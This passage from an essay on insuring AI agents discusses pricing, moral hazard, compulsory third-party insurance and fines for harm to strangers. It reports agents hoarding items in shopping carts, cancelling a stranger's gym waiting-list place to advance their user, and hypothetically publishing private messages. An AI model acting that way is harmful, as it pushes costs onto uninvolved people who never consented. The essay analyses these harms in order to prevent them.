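The researchers acknowledge that the main obstacle will be pricing the insurance accurately. Car insurers have decades of claims to study, while the public record of agents' mistakes is short and unreliable. Early underwriters would have to rely on laboratory tests and would probably charge too much or refuse coverage too often.

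Insurance can also make providers careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes. The collateral reduces this problem if the provider loses it first and the underwriter covers only the remaining loss. The underwriter, in turn, has an incentive to reject valid claims, so the standard would need a trustworthy way to verify what the agent did.

If an agent were insured, a bank would know who was liable when a transaction went wrong. The bank could still refuse to admit the agent, but it would need to give a reason other than uncertainty about liability.

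### Losses that fall on strangers

Some mistakes harm other people but none of the decision-makers. When agents held items in carts at The RealReal, other shoppers missed out on them. When an agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list, the agent's user moved up. If the decision belonged to whoever bears the loss, it would belong to these strangers, but nobody asks them before the agent acts.

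The law could make one of the decision-makers pay for such harm. The person who lost her place might be able to sue, but she is unlikely to over a $20 class, even if she discovers an agent was responsible. A regulator's fine would work better for small losses spread over many people. If hoarding cost 5,000 shoppers $4 each, no shopper would sue, but a $20,000 fine would give the agent provider a reason to stop it.

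Platforms also have some reason to protect other shoppers, who are customers too. But a platform loses little if an annoyed shopper comes back the next day. A platform with few competitors can expect her to, so it has less reason to prevent the harm than she does.

Compulsory insurance might come closest to giving strangers a say. Many countries let drivers decide whether to insure their own cars but require them to insure against injuring others. The Agentic Risk Standard, as Lichtenberg describes it, is like insurance on the driver's own car, since underwriting is optional and reimburses the user. A law could require agent providers to insure against harm to others as well. An underwriter that had to compensate the person on the waiting list would want to know whether the agent respects other people's bookings, while the user has little reason to ask.

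Even with insurance, victims would have to notice the harm and trace it to an agent, so the insurance would depend on agents identifying themselves. Insurance would also do little where money is a poor remedy, such as when an agent publishes a stranger's private messages. A platform or a legislature would have to prohibit such actions, even though neither bears the loss.
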